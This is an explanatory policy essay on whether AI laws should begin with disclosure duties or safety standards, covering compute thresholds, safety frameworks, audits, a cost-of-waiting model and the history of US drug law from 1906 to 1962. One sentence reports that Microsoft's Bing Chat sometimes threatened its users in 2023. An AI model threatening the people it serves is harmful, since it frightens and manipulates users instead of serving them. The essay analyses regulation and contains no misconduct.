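# Disclosure first, safety standards later: the order of AI legislation

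## What baseline laws, minimum standards and frontier rules are

Laws on artificial intelligence place duties on the companies that build AI systems and sometimes on the people who use them. Some require disclosure, which means a company must publish or report what it has built, how it tested the product for danger and what went wrong after release. Others set safety standards that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. A legislature starting from nothing can require disclosure first and add safety standards later, or it can set the standards from the start. Supporters of starting with disclosure mostly argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards, while their opponents fear that the standards will never follow.

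### The three layers

Proposals for step-by-step AI legislation usually have three layers. Baseline legislation is a first general law made up mostly of disclosure duties, which require a developer to tell the public or a regulator about a model, its risks or the developer's own practices. It doesn't specify how safe the model has to be. Under minimum standards, a legislature, agency or standards body other than the developer sets a required level of safety or design feature, and nobody may lawfully sell a product that doesn't meet the standard. The remaining layer is special rules for frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

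Frontier rules are defined by which developers they cover, so a frontier rule can be either a disclosure duty or a minimum standard. California's SB 53 covers only frontier developers and mainly requires them to produce documents and reports, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that awaited the governor's signature in October 2025, also covered only large developers, but it set a vague minimum standard by barring them from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". During the drafting of the EU's AI Act, Stanford CRFM, a university centre for research on foundation models, proposed that nearly all providers of such models should make disclosures and that only high-impact ones should face stricter duties. A legislature's first AI law can therefore apply only to frontier models and require only disclosure.

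### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Its first example is a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon. The definition says "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes come before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. The paper concedes that the definition is too imprecise for a statute. A company needs to know whether a law covers it, preferably before it pays for training.

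Legislatures have mostly met that need with a compute threshold, which classes a model as a frontier model if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California sets the number at 10^26. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^26.

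The rules count operations as a proxy for capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training computation rises, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler add several administrative reasons. A developer can count operations easily and can estimate the total before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. It cannot easily reduce the total without weakening the model. A cloud provider can confirm the count without seeing the model's inner workings. The threshold also spares small companies because computation costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental.

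Computation is a crude proxy for risk, as they also acknowledge. It correlates loosely with prediction error, as does prediction error with capability and capability with risk, and these correlations shift over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, developers could match today's 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations in about two years at the slow end of the range, or about seven months at the fast end.

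Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it sample many answers or reason at length before it replies. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and an emerging British code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to this computation. According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that does more computation when it is used. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), identify three more ways to stay below a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of other models. Narrow systems fall outside these rules altogether, and Anderljung and colleagues would leave them to more targeted laws. They describe a drug-discovery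 program, not a foundation model, that produced over 40,000 candidates when researchers asked it for maximally toxic molecules.

California's threshold counts more than the initial large training run, which now looks like a better choice than Heim and Koessler's early recommendation to count only that run. They recommended this partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have since grown in relative importance. California's count still leaves out computation at the time of use.

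Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they seem to. Ansari accepts the threshold as a first screen, and Heim and Koessler want it to be only that. They reason that a crude measure should trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, and that heavier duties should depend on better measures, such as the test results. If they are right, a compute threshold is good enough for deciding who must publish a report but a poor way to decide who may not release a model. Stanford CRFM would have based the threshold on demonstrated impact instead of compute, using figures such as the number of users or dependent applications, which a developer cannot know before release.

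### Kinds of standard

A developer might test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen. Lawmakers can address this danger with quite different rules. In *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*, Coglianese sorts rules by whether they command an action or a result, and by whether they target one contributing cause or the whole problem. The grid below applies that scheme to the pathogen case.

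| | Commands an action | Commands a result |
|---|---|---|
| **One cause** | Design standard: install a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses | Performance standard: in a set trial, the model may raise novices' success by no more than 10 percentage points |
| **Whole problem** | Process standard: assess the risk before each release, record the result, act on it | General duty: release no model that poses an unreasonable risk |

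An inspector can easily check a design standard that requires a filter, since the filter is either there or missing. But a developer could comply by installing a useless filter, and would break the law by using a safer method instead. A performance standard avoids both problems. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, describes it as a goal, often a threshold the company must stay above or below, with the company choosing how to meet it. Since the early 1990s, presidential orders have directed US agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, according to *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* in The Regulatory Review. But a performance standard needs a test that people trust, and for many AI risks it is doubtful that one exists.

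A process standard requires a company to have a procedure for managing a risk but leaves most of the procedure's content to the company. Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, use the title's term for this approach and note that other scholars have called it "enforced self-regulation" or "systems-based" standards. Process standards fall between disclosure and minimum standards, and most baseline laws for frontier models contain one.

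A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model fails those tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks share a core approach: the developer defines levels of capability, then strengthens security and tightens controls on release when a model reaches one. The developer sets these capability thresholds, whereas the legislature sets the compute threshold.

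Outside reviewers can check a developer's safety framework in two ways. In a compliance audit, they examine whether the developer follows the framework. In an adequacy assessment, they judge whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the same distinction between compliance and adequacy reviews.

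### One test under four laws

This example of the pathogen test uses invented numbers. A developer large enough to be covered by every law below recruits 100 people without laboratory training and gives them a harmless planning task that stands in for making a pathogen. Fifty use only internet search, and five of them produce a workable plan. The other fifty also have the model, and fifteen of them succeed. The model has therefore raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 percentage points. The developer wrote in its safety framework that it will add safeguards before release if the gain exceeds 25 points. Because the gain is smaller than that, the developer plans to release the model without adding safeguards. In this example, that release would be unsafe.

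**A disclosure law.** California's statute (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework with thresholds that it defines itself. Our developer publishes the 25-point line and, before release, a report summarising the risk assessment and its results. It may then release the model. If the gain had been 30 points, releasing the model without the safeguards would have been unlawful, because the developer must comply with its own framework. A law that required only publication would not have prohibited even that release.

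The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems. The auditor would check that the trial took place as the framework describes, compare the measured gain of 20 points with the framework's threshold of 25, and report that the developer had complied. An audit would expose a developer that had tested six people instead of a hundred, or had published a gain of 20 points when its records showed 28. But it would not call for the auditor to judge whether 25 was a sensible threshold, and the release would remain lawful.

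**An adequacy assessment.** The same bill provides for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess the very largest developers. They judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An assessor might conclude that 25 points is far too lax and recommend a limit of 10 points and a filter. The developer then has 14 days to explain in writing what it has done or will do, and the assessor has seven days to give an opinion on that response. This part of the bill penalises developers that refuse access, fail to report or misstate the facts, but an unfavourable assessment does not by itself make the release unlawful. If the assessor sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of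 Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may order the developer to stop. Congress could write a stricter law that bars anyone from releasing a model without a favourable assessment.

Under a **minimum standard**, an agency might prohibit the release of any model that raises novices' success by more than 10 points in a prescribed trial. A 20-point gain would then make the release unlawful, whatever the developer wrote in its framework. The agency would also have to prescribe the trial's size. With only fifty people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a 20-point gain runs from about 5 to 35 points, so chance alone could move the result across either the agency's limit or the developer's.

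### How a law can stage its steps

A legislature can put several steps into one act, most simply by setting phased dates. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. A start date can also depend on an event. The act's duty to undergo adequacy assessments would begin no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first assessor with capacity to take on the work, so it would never begin if nobody qualified. A provision can depend on funding too. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the California act's plan for a public computing cluster takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

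Lawmakers who phase in requirements by date must decide the content of each step at the start, while those who delegate rule-making set the subject and a deadline and leave the content to an agency. The House bill would give an official in the Commerce Department 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for staying flexible "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". The agency can then take the next step without another vote by lawmakers, but the strength of the requirements depends on who runs the agency.

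A review clause requires someone to review the law at set intervals. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", and only the legislature can adopt the changes. Under the House bill, the Commerce official could raise the compute threshold without Congress, but not lower it, and would have to review it at least every two years. Heim and Koessler give a reason for raising thresholds, which is that cheaper computation brings ever smaller companies over them. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling at close to the estimated rates, a threshold that is too high is the more dangerous error, and the official would have no power to correct it.

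A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a second vote, when lawmakers can replace disclosure duties with standards. If they deadlock, the disclosure duties expire and no standards replace them.

The remaining option is to pass a baseline law and leave everything else to a separate later act. This needs no special clause, and the later legislature can draw on what the disclosures have revealed. But no one is obliged to pass the second act, and those who want standards have to assemble a majority again.

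## The arguments about which should come first

People who argue about the order of AI legislation mostly agree that detailed safety standards should come after disclosure duties. They disagree about what should bind developers in the meantime, and about whether those standards will ever come. Someone who expects a second law within two years can accept a first law that leaves the level of safety open, but someone who expects no second law will want a safety duty in the first.

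### What the main proposals ask for

Anderljung and colleagues name three building blocks for regulating frontier models: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting duties that let a regulator see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply with the standards. They number the blocks but don't say a legislature must build them in that order, though they do treat some as more urgent. Governments, they wrote in 2023, could encourage work on standards and consider reporting duties straight away. They thought licensing, under which a developer needs the government's permission to release a model or even to train one, should wait until there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Licensing the models of 2023, in their view, could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

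In this scheme, work on standards starts alongside reporting. Developers try out safety practices, outside experts help turn the useful ones into best practice, standards bodies adopt them, and a government may eventually make them compulsory. The paper includes a first draft of such standards, under which developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide how to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A legislature that starts with disclosure can therefore fund work on standards during the disclosure years and postpone only the date when they become compulsory.

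*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against politicians, investors and academics who would delay even a disclosure law until there is strong evidence of harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, wrote that lawmakers should leave the existing rules alone until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. In reply, the paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

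They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because ignorance about AI is a reason to require the documents that would reduce it. This puts them closer to the supporters of disclosure first than their title suggests. But their list of 15 measures goes well beyond publishing a safety framework, and includes registering models with the government, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having an independent party assess each frontier model's risks. A legislature could follow this reasoning and require an outside assessment in its first AI law, because an assessor can produce evidence without the power to stop a release.

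*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by academics for the state's governor in 2025, also argues for transparency and warns that early choices are hard to undo. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers disclosure sufficient and prescriptive rules premature, and he has drafted a statute on that basis. A legislature that agreed with him would have no reason to schedule prescriptive rules for later.

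### How specific a rule should be

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting developers under a binding safety duty from the beginning, but wording most of it as a principle. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a specific rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. A principle for frontier AI might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. New York's RAISE Act contained a general duty of this kind.

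To decide how specific a requirement should be, they ask four questions about it:

- How well do people understand the risk? If they understand it poorly, a specific rule will probably miss the danger or impose needless costs.
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risk? If it isn't, a principle will often work better.
- How important is legal certainty? The more it matters, the stronger the case for a specific rule.
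- Do the developers' own interests match the aim of the rule? If they diverge, the law should either prescribe the behaviour or have someone watch closely how developers interpret the principle.

Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail depends on each body's expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, whose interests each serves, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise it.

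Schuett and colleagues apply the test to nine safety practices from a British government paper. One is testing models for dangerous capabilities, which includes red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. The risks are poorly understood and keep changing, and it is unclear what good testing looks like. A model's measured ability depends heavily on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what the model can do. The best methods differ between models, and the developer's own staff usually know most about them. The test therefore supports an abstract requirement, even in voluntary standards.

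For the pathogen trial described earlier, the most abstract requirement would tell the developer to use adequate testing methods. A slightly more specific one would name biological weapons as a subject for testing, call for outside testers and require the developer to take the results into account when deciding whether to release the model. The most specific would set the task, the number of volunteers and how testers prompt the model. Schuett and colleagues think it is too early for the most specific version.

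Their fourth question points to the opposite conclusion, though. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to test it gently, and weak attempts to elicit the model's capabilities produce reassuring results without anyone lying. To address this, Schuett and colleagues propose supervision by regulators with the power to investigate and to correct bad practice, some of whom might work permanently in developers' offices. Before release, developers might also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

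The same test leads to a different result for reporting. Schuett and colleagues think reporting rules should already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what information a government needs and developers have commercial reasons to withhold it. This supports the idea that lawmakers can write detailed disclosure rules years before detailed testing rules. They expect the other requirements to become more specific as best practices emerge, but they want the principle to be binding in the meantime, so their argument doesn't support disclosure alone.

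Their proposal depends on regulators being better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That seems generally right, since it is easier to find a flaw in a safety case than to specify in advance what every safety case must contain. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the regulator has no view on that, the developer's view prevails, and for a while the principle adds little to a disclosure law.

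### Whether disclosure supplies the evidence that standards need

Whoever writes a safety standard needs to know which tests predict harm, which safeguards work and how much they cost. Developers hold much of this information. Those who want disclosure to come first argue that a baseline law would get developers to disclose it.

Casper and colleagues give two reasons to think that evidence of AI risks won't come out unless the law requires it. First, companies choose what to share. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to it. Second, companies may avoid producing the evidence at all. Lawyers commonly warn employees against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer can use the document in court. A legal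 duty to assess and record risks would create evidence that might not otherwise exist, which voluntary publication cannot do.

The best long-running measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Academic researchers launched it with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), partly to encourage developers to share more. It scores companies against 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its tests for risk or the amount of computation it used in training. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

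| Edition | How the researchers got the information | Companies scored | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Collected public information, then let companies contest their scores | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | Asked companies to submit reports | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | Received reports from seven companies and gathered information on six themselves | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise and fall in the mean is hard to interpret because the method changed each time. In 2024 companies could publish new information in the reports they sent to the researchers, and did so for 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of that year's rise. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Six companies that also appeared in 2024 lost between 2 and 37 points, but the new indicators affected their scores too.

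Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is one clear case that doesn't depend on the scoring. It disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the highest scorers. The safest conclusion from the three editions is that voluntary disclosure does not reliably grow, and that companies can stop providing it.

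The gaps in what companies publish matter more than the averages for anyone trying to turn a developer's test into a performance standard. In 2025 most companies reported some evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

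The Index can't show what a legal duty would produce, because most of the disclosure it measures has been voluntary. If companies publish little about training data because nobody compels them to, a law would help a lot. But they might respond to a law with long documents that leave the same gaps. The Index doesn't count confidential reports to a regulator, and it awards points for publication without establishing that the product is safe. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but signing was voluntary, so the signers may already have been more open.

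A baseline law could fill some of the gaps if it told developers exactly what to report. Suppose five developers each test whether their model helps novices plan a pathogen, and each picks its own task, number of volunteers and way of prompting the model. A regulator couldn't compare the five results, so they would be of little use in deciding where to set a limit. A law that prescribed a single trial would make the results comparable, but Schuett and colleagues think prescribing tests is premature. The law could instead let developers design their own trials but require them to report the same details about each one, including the task, the number of participants and the elicitation methods. Other researchers could then repeat the trials and learn which designs give stable results. I expect a law like this would contribute more to later standards than a general duty to publish a summary,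 although it would also be more intrusive.

Incident reports about ordinary failures also do less to help prevent rare catastrophes. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. A legislature that waits for incidents may get its evidence of a rare catastrophic risk from the catastrophe itself. To act earlier, it has to rely on tests and forecasts that some people will always call speculative.

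### Whether disclosure builds regulators' capacity

Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise enforces less and is more likely to end up serving the industry it oversees. A disclosure law could give the regulator's staff practice, since reading many safety frameworks and incident reports should make them better at writing a standard. An early mistake in reading a report would also do less damage than setting a bad limit that every developer must follow.

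This only works if somebody in government has to read the documents. A law that requires developers to put a framework on their websites doesn't require anyone in government to read it. Reading also takes a lot of labour. Wan and colleagues needed a year to complete the 2025 Index, which covered 13 companies. They used AI agents to search for information but reviewed every result by hand. They were mostly checking whether information was public, which is easier than judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

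A law that sets standards can build capacity too, because an agency that must set a limit has to hire people who can. American nuclear regulators began by writing specific rules. According to Schuett and colleagues, they could draw on more expertise than the industry had, because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators start with less expertise than the companies, which is a good reason to give them money, staff and access to developers' records early. Whether they should also delay setting standards depends on how much harm a bad standard would do.

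### Whether the first law helps or hinders the second

Disclosure laws are probably easier to pass because they require less of companies. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly promised to carry out even the heaviest duties on the paper's list, such as risk assessments. Casper and colleagues also think the worst result of a registration duty based on a compute threshold is that some companies fill in forms the regulator didn't need. California's recent history is consistent with the claim that disclosure laws are easier to pass. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with heavier safety duties, and said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. The following year the state enacted SB 53.

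Critics can reply that such a law passes easily because it changes so little. They are partly right, but a duty to keep publishing is worth having even if a company already publishes. A legal duty would, for example, have removed AI21 Labs' freedom to stop disclosing its energy use.

Passing a disclosure law easily is also weak evidence that safety standards will pass. A company that accepts reporting duties can still oppose standards, and can ask for more evidence each time someone proposes them. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used this tactic for decades. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Opponents of AI standards can do the same unless the disclosure law specifies how much evidence is enough. Lawmakers could partly prevent this by specifying in that law which finding would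 start work on a standard. For example, the law could order an agency to begin rule-making once two developers report that their models substantially help novices plan a pathogen.

Advocates of stricter rules worry instead that a weak law relieves the pressure for a strong one. After a vote on AI safety, legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem and move on. Companies can cite the new law as proof that the industry is regulated. If a federal disclosure law displaced state law, it would also remove the pressure that comes from the states.

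Some in industry fear the opposite, that disclosure will lead to ever heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that if process rules lead to substantive ones, it will be because policymakers found the disclosed information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good answer to the charge of overreach, but advocates of stricter rules can't learn from it how likely a second law is, and the paper doesn't count how often disclosure laws have led to standards.

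Disclosure seems more likely to keep up the pressure when outsiders can use the documents against a careless developer. Two of the 15 measures on Casper and colleagues' list are meant to stop documentation from becoming a formality. One gives the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. The other lets courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers, so that a company with unusually thin precautions would have to explain them to a judge. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the laws and proposals of Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US in February 2025, they rated three of the seven as having the first measure in part and none as having it in full. None had the second even in part, so these baseline laws require documentation but leave out much of what would make it useful.

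### Whether early standards lock in bad tests

The best argument for delaying standards is that the available tests may measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and others (2024), which found that many benchmarks designed to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected how capable a model was in general. A legal minimum score on such a benchmark would favour more capable models and could let a dangerous one through. Social bias is another example. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but the same model still shows subtler biases in how it describes them. It would pass a test for hostile statements even though much of its bias remained.

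Companies also learn to satisfy the test. Schuett and colleagues mention the emissions scandal in which Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised when a car was being tested and cut pollution only then. A developer that knows the official questions could train its model on them, with or without meaning to cheat. This would be hard to detect because data on the overlap between training material and test questions is missing.

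Anderljung and colleagues say that acting too early risks ossification, in which rules harden around an immature understanding of the technology. Companies build their procedures around the first standard, auditors train on it, and those who have paid to comply may resist a change. US nuclear regulation suggests how slow a correction can be. Schuett and colleagues report that regulators began to move away from specific rules in the 1990s, after it became clear that the rules were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

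The first of three replies to this argument is that lawmakers can impose a principle instead of a test, as Schuett and colleagues propose. A duty to keep risk acceptable still applies when a benchmark goes out of date. But under such a duty, developers don't know in advance exactly what they must do, and a regulator has to make a new case each time.

Another reply is that an agency can revise standards faster than a legislature can. That is usually true, but Schuett and colleagues caution that standards bodies can also be slow when many parties have to agree. The European standards meant to support the AI Act have run late.

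The most damaging reply seems to be that disclosure laws can also make early choices hard to change. If a statute defines frontier models by a compute threshold and lets each developer choose its own danger levels, companies, auditors and courts will get used to both. A developer that has published a 25-point limit for its pathogen trial will treat a later legal limit of 10 points as a costly change. The California report's warning that early choices are hard to undo therefore applies to disclosure laws too. That warning is a reason to take care over the first law, whatever it contains, and doesn't by itself justify leaving standards out.

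### An invented example of the cost of waiting

Waiting may produce a better safety standard, but it leaves people unprotected for longer, and the law that sets it may never pass. The following example illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers.

Suppose AI causes the same amount of harm every year for ten years. A good standard prevents 60% of each year's harm and a bad one prevents 10%. If the legislature sets the standard today, it has a 0.4 chance of choosing a good one, so the standard prevents 30% of each year's harm on average (0.4 × 60% plus 0.6 × 10%). If the legislature first requires disclosure for two years, what it learns raises the chance of a good standard to 0.8 and the average to 50%. The totals in the table count one year's harm as 1.

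| Choice | Chance of a good standard | Average share of harm prevented | Years in force | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard today | 0.4 | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Set it after two years of disclosure | 0.8 | 50% | 8 | 4.0 |

Waiting yields a total of 4.0, compared with 3.0 for acting today, but only if the second law passes. If the probability that it passes is 0.75, the expected total from waiting falls to 3.0, so waiting is better only if the probability is higher.

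The early standard might also improve. If it has an even chance of being raised to the 50% level after two years, it prevents 0.6 in the first two years and then an average of 40% a year for eight years, another 3.2. The total is 3.8, so waiting is now better only if the second law has a more than 0.95 probability of passing. If the chance of revision is higher than about 0.63, waiting is worse even if the second law is certain to pass.

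The argument for waiting therefore holds only if a legislature can pass a new standard much more easily than it can revise an old one. That could be true, because companies that have already paid to comply with the old standard may defend it. But many obstacles to revising a standard, such as a deadlocked legislature or well-funded opposition, would also block a new one. If revising an old standard and passing a new one are equally likely, acting today is better at every probability in this example.

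The result also depends on how much the legislature learns from disclosure. If two years of it raise the chance of a good standard from 0.4 to only 0.55, waiting prevents at most 3.0 and can't be the better choice. The gaps in what companies currently publish make this a real possibility and are a reason to specify what developers must report.

The assumption that harm stays constant favours acting today. If harm grows each year, a smaller share of it occurs in the first two years, so there is less to lose by waiting. With no chance of revision, the required probability then falls from 0.75 towards 0.6, but never below it. However, the risk of an irreversible disaster in the first two years would be a strong argument for acting today.

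The model leaves out the cost of compliance. Including it would strengthen the case for waiting, because companies would pay to comply with an early standard for ten years, instead of eight for a later one, and the early standard would more often be a bad one. Anderljung and colleagues worry that some of the burden would fall on safety research.

It also leaves out any harm that disclosure prevents by itself. A developer that has to record a danger, and knows that a court may read the record, has a reason to fix the danger. Suppose disclosure alone prevents 5% of each year's harm, and the 50% figure for the later standard already includes this effect. If there is no chance of revising the early standard, the second law then needs a probability of passing of about 0.69 instead of 0.75. But a legislature that sets a standard today can get the same benefit by requiring disclosure in the same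 act.

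## American drug law from 1906 to 1962: labels first, safety later

American drug law developed in the order that supporters of starting with disclosure have in mind for AI. Congress regulated the labels and purity of medicines in 1906, required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, and required evidence that a medicine works in 1962. The case for waiting depends on the later laws passing, and in this case they did. But the safety law took 32 years, and an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in the autumn before Congress passed it.

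The Bureau of Chemistry, part of the Department of Agriculture, enforced the 1906 Act and became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930.

| Law | Event before it | What a drug maker had to do | What the regulator could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Upton Sinclair's novel about meat-packing | Meet published standards of strength and purity or state the difference on the label; list certain dangerous ingredients; print nothing false | Nothing before sale; the government could seize goods and prosecute afterwards |
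| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Apply before sale with evidence that the drug was safe; label it with directions for safe use | An application with inadequate evidence of safety, if the FDA acted within 60 days |
| Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Also show in well-controlled studies that the drug worked for its intended use | Any new drug without evidence of both; a drug could no longer go on sale because the FDA had stayed silent |

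### The label law

Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879 before Sinclair's *The Jungle* provided the final impetus for the 1906 Act. The FDA's *Part I*, the first page of its account of the three laws, explains that the Act relied on regulating labels and did not require approval before sale. A drug had to match the strength, quality and purity standards in two standard reference works, but a maker could sell a different version by saying so on the label. The label also had to give the amount of any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. Food makers faced something closer to a minimum standard, because the Act banned added ingredients that posed a health hazard.

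Under the 1906 Act, the government had to find a bad drug after it went on sale and then prove its case in court. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how hard this was. In 1910 officials seized a large quantity of a worthless product called Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, but the Supreme Court ruled against them because the Act didn't cover false claims that a drug worked. Congress amended the Act in 1912, but prosecutors then had to show that the seller intended to defraud, meaning that he knew the product was worthless. A former shirt salesman sold Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed a jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

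The 1906 Act was therefore weak even as a disclosure law. An AI disclosure law would have the same fault if a regulator had to prove that a developer knew its published risk summary was wrong.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported a demand for a liquid version. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity before the company distributed 240 gallons. A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have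 revealed the danger.

The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association. Ballentine puts the final toll at more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, and Meadows puts it at 107. Cavers, a law professor, gives the lowest figure, at least 73 and perhaps over 90, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, written about five months after that Act passed.

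The label law could not have kept Massengill's elixir off the market. Massengill did not have to test a new medicine or tell the government anything before selling it, and selling a toxic drug was not illegal. Makers generally didn't have to list a drug's ingredients either, and this label did not mention diethylene glycol. An "elixir" was supposed to be a solution in alcohol, and this one contained no alcohol, so the FDA could seize it for misbranding. The agency made 25 such seizures. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it.

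Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search and recovered all but about six gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that the recovery saved as many as 4,000 lives, roughly the number who would have died if the recovered stock had killed at the same rate as the six gallons.

### What the disaster changed in the 1938 Act

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers helped draft it, so his account is well informed but not neutral. The drafters worked within the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after they had occurred. Cavers thought a licensing system would greatly improve protection if it were feasible. But he judged it politically impracticable, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems of a comprehensive system.

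Much of the five-year fight was about enforcement. Drug makers wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted the courts to have more power to overturn the FDA's limits on poison residues. Under the 1906 Act, the FDA had to persuade a jury, case by case, that a seemingly tiny residue was dangerous. If its limits had the force of law, it would only have to show that the fruit exceeded them, which would make the general prohibition on dangerous residues easier to enforce.

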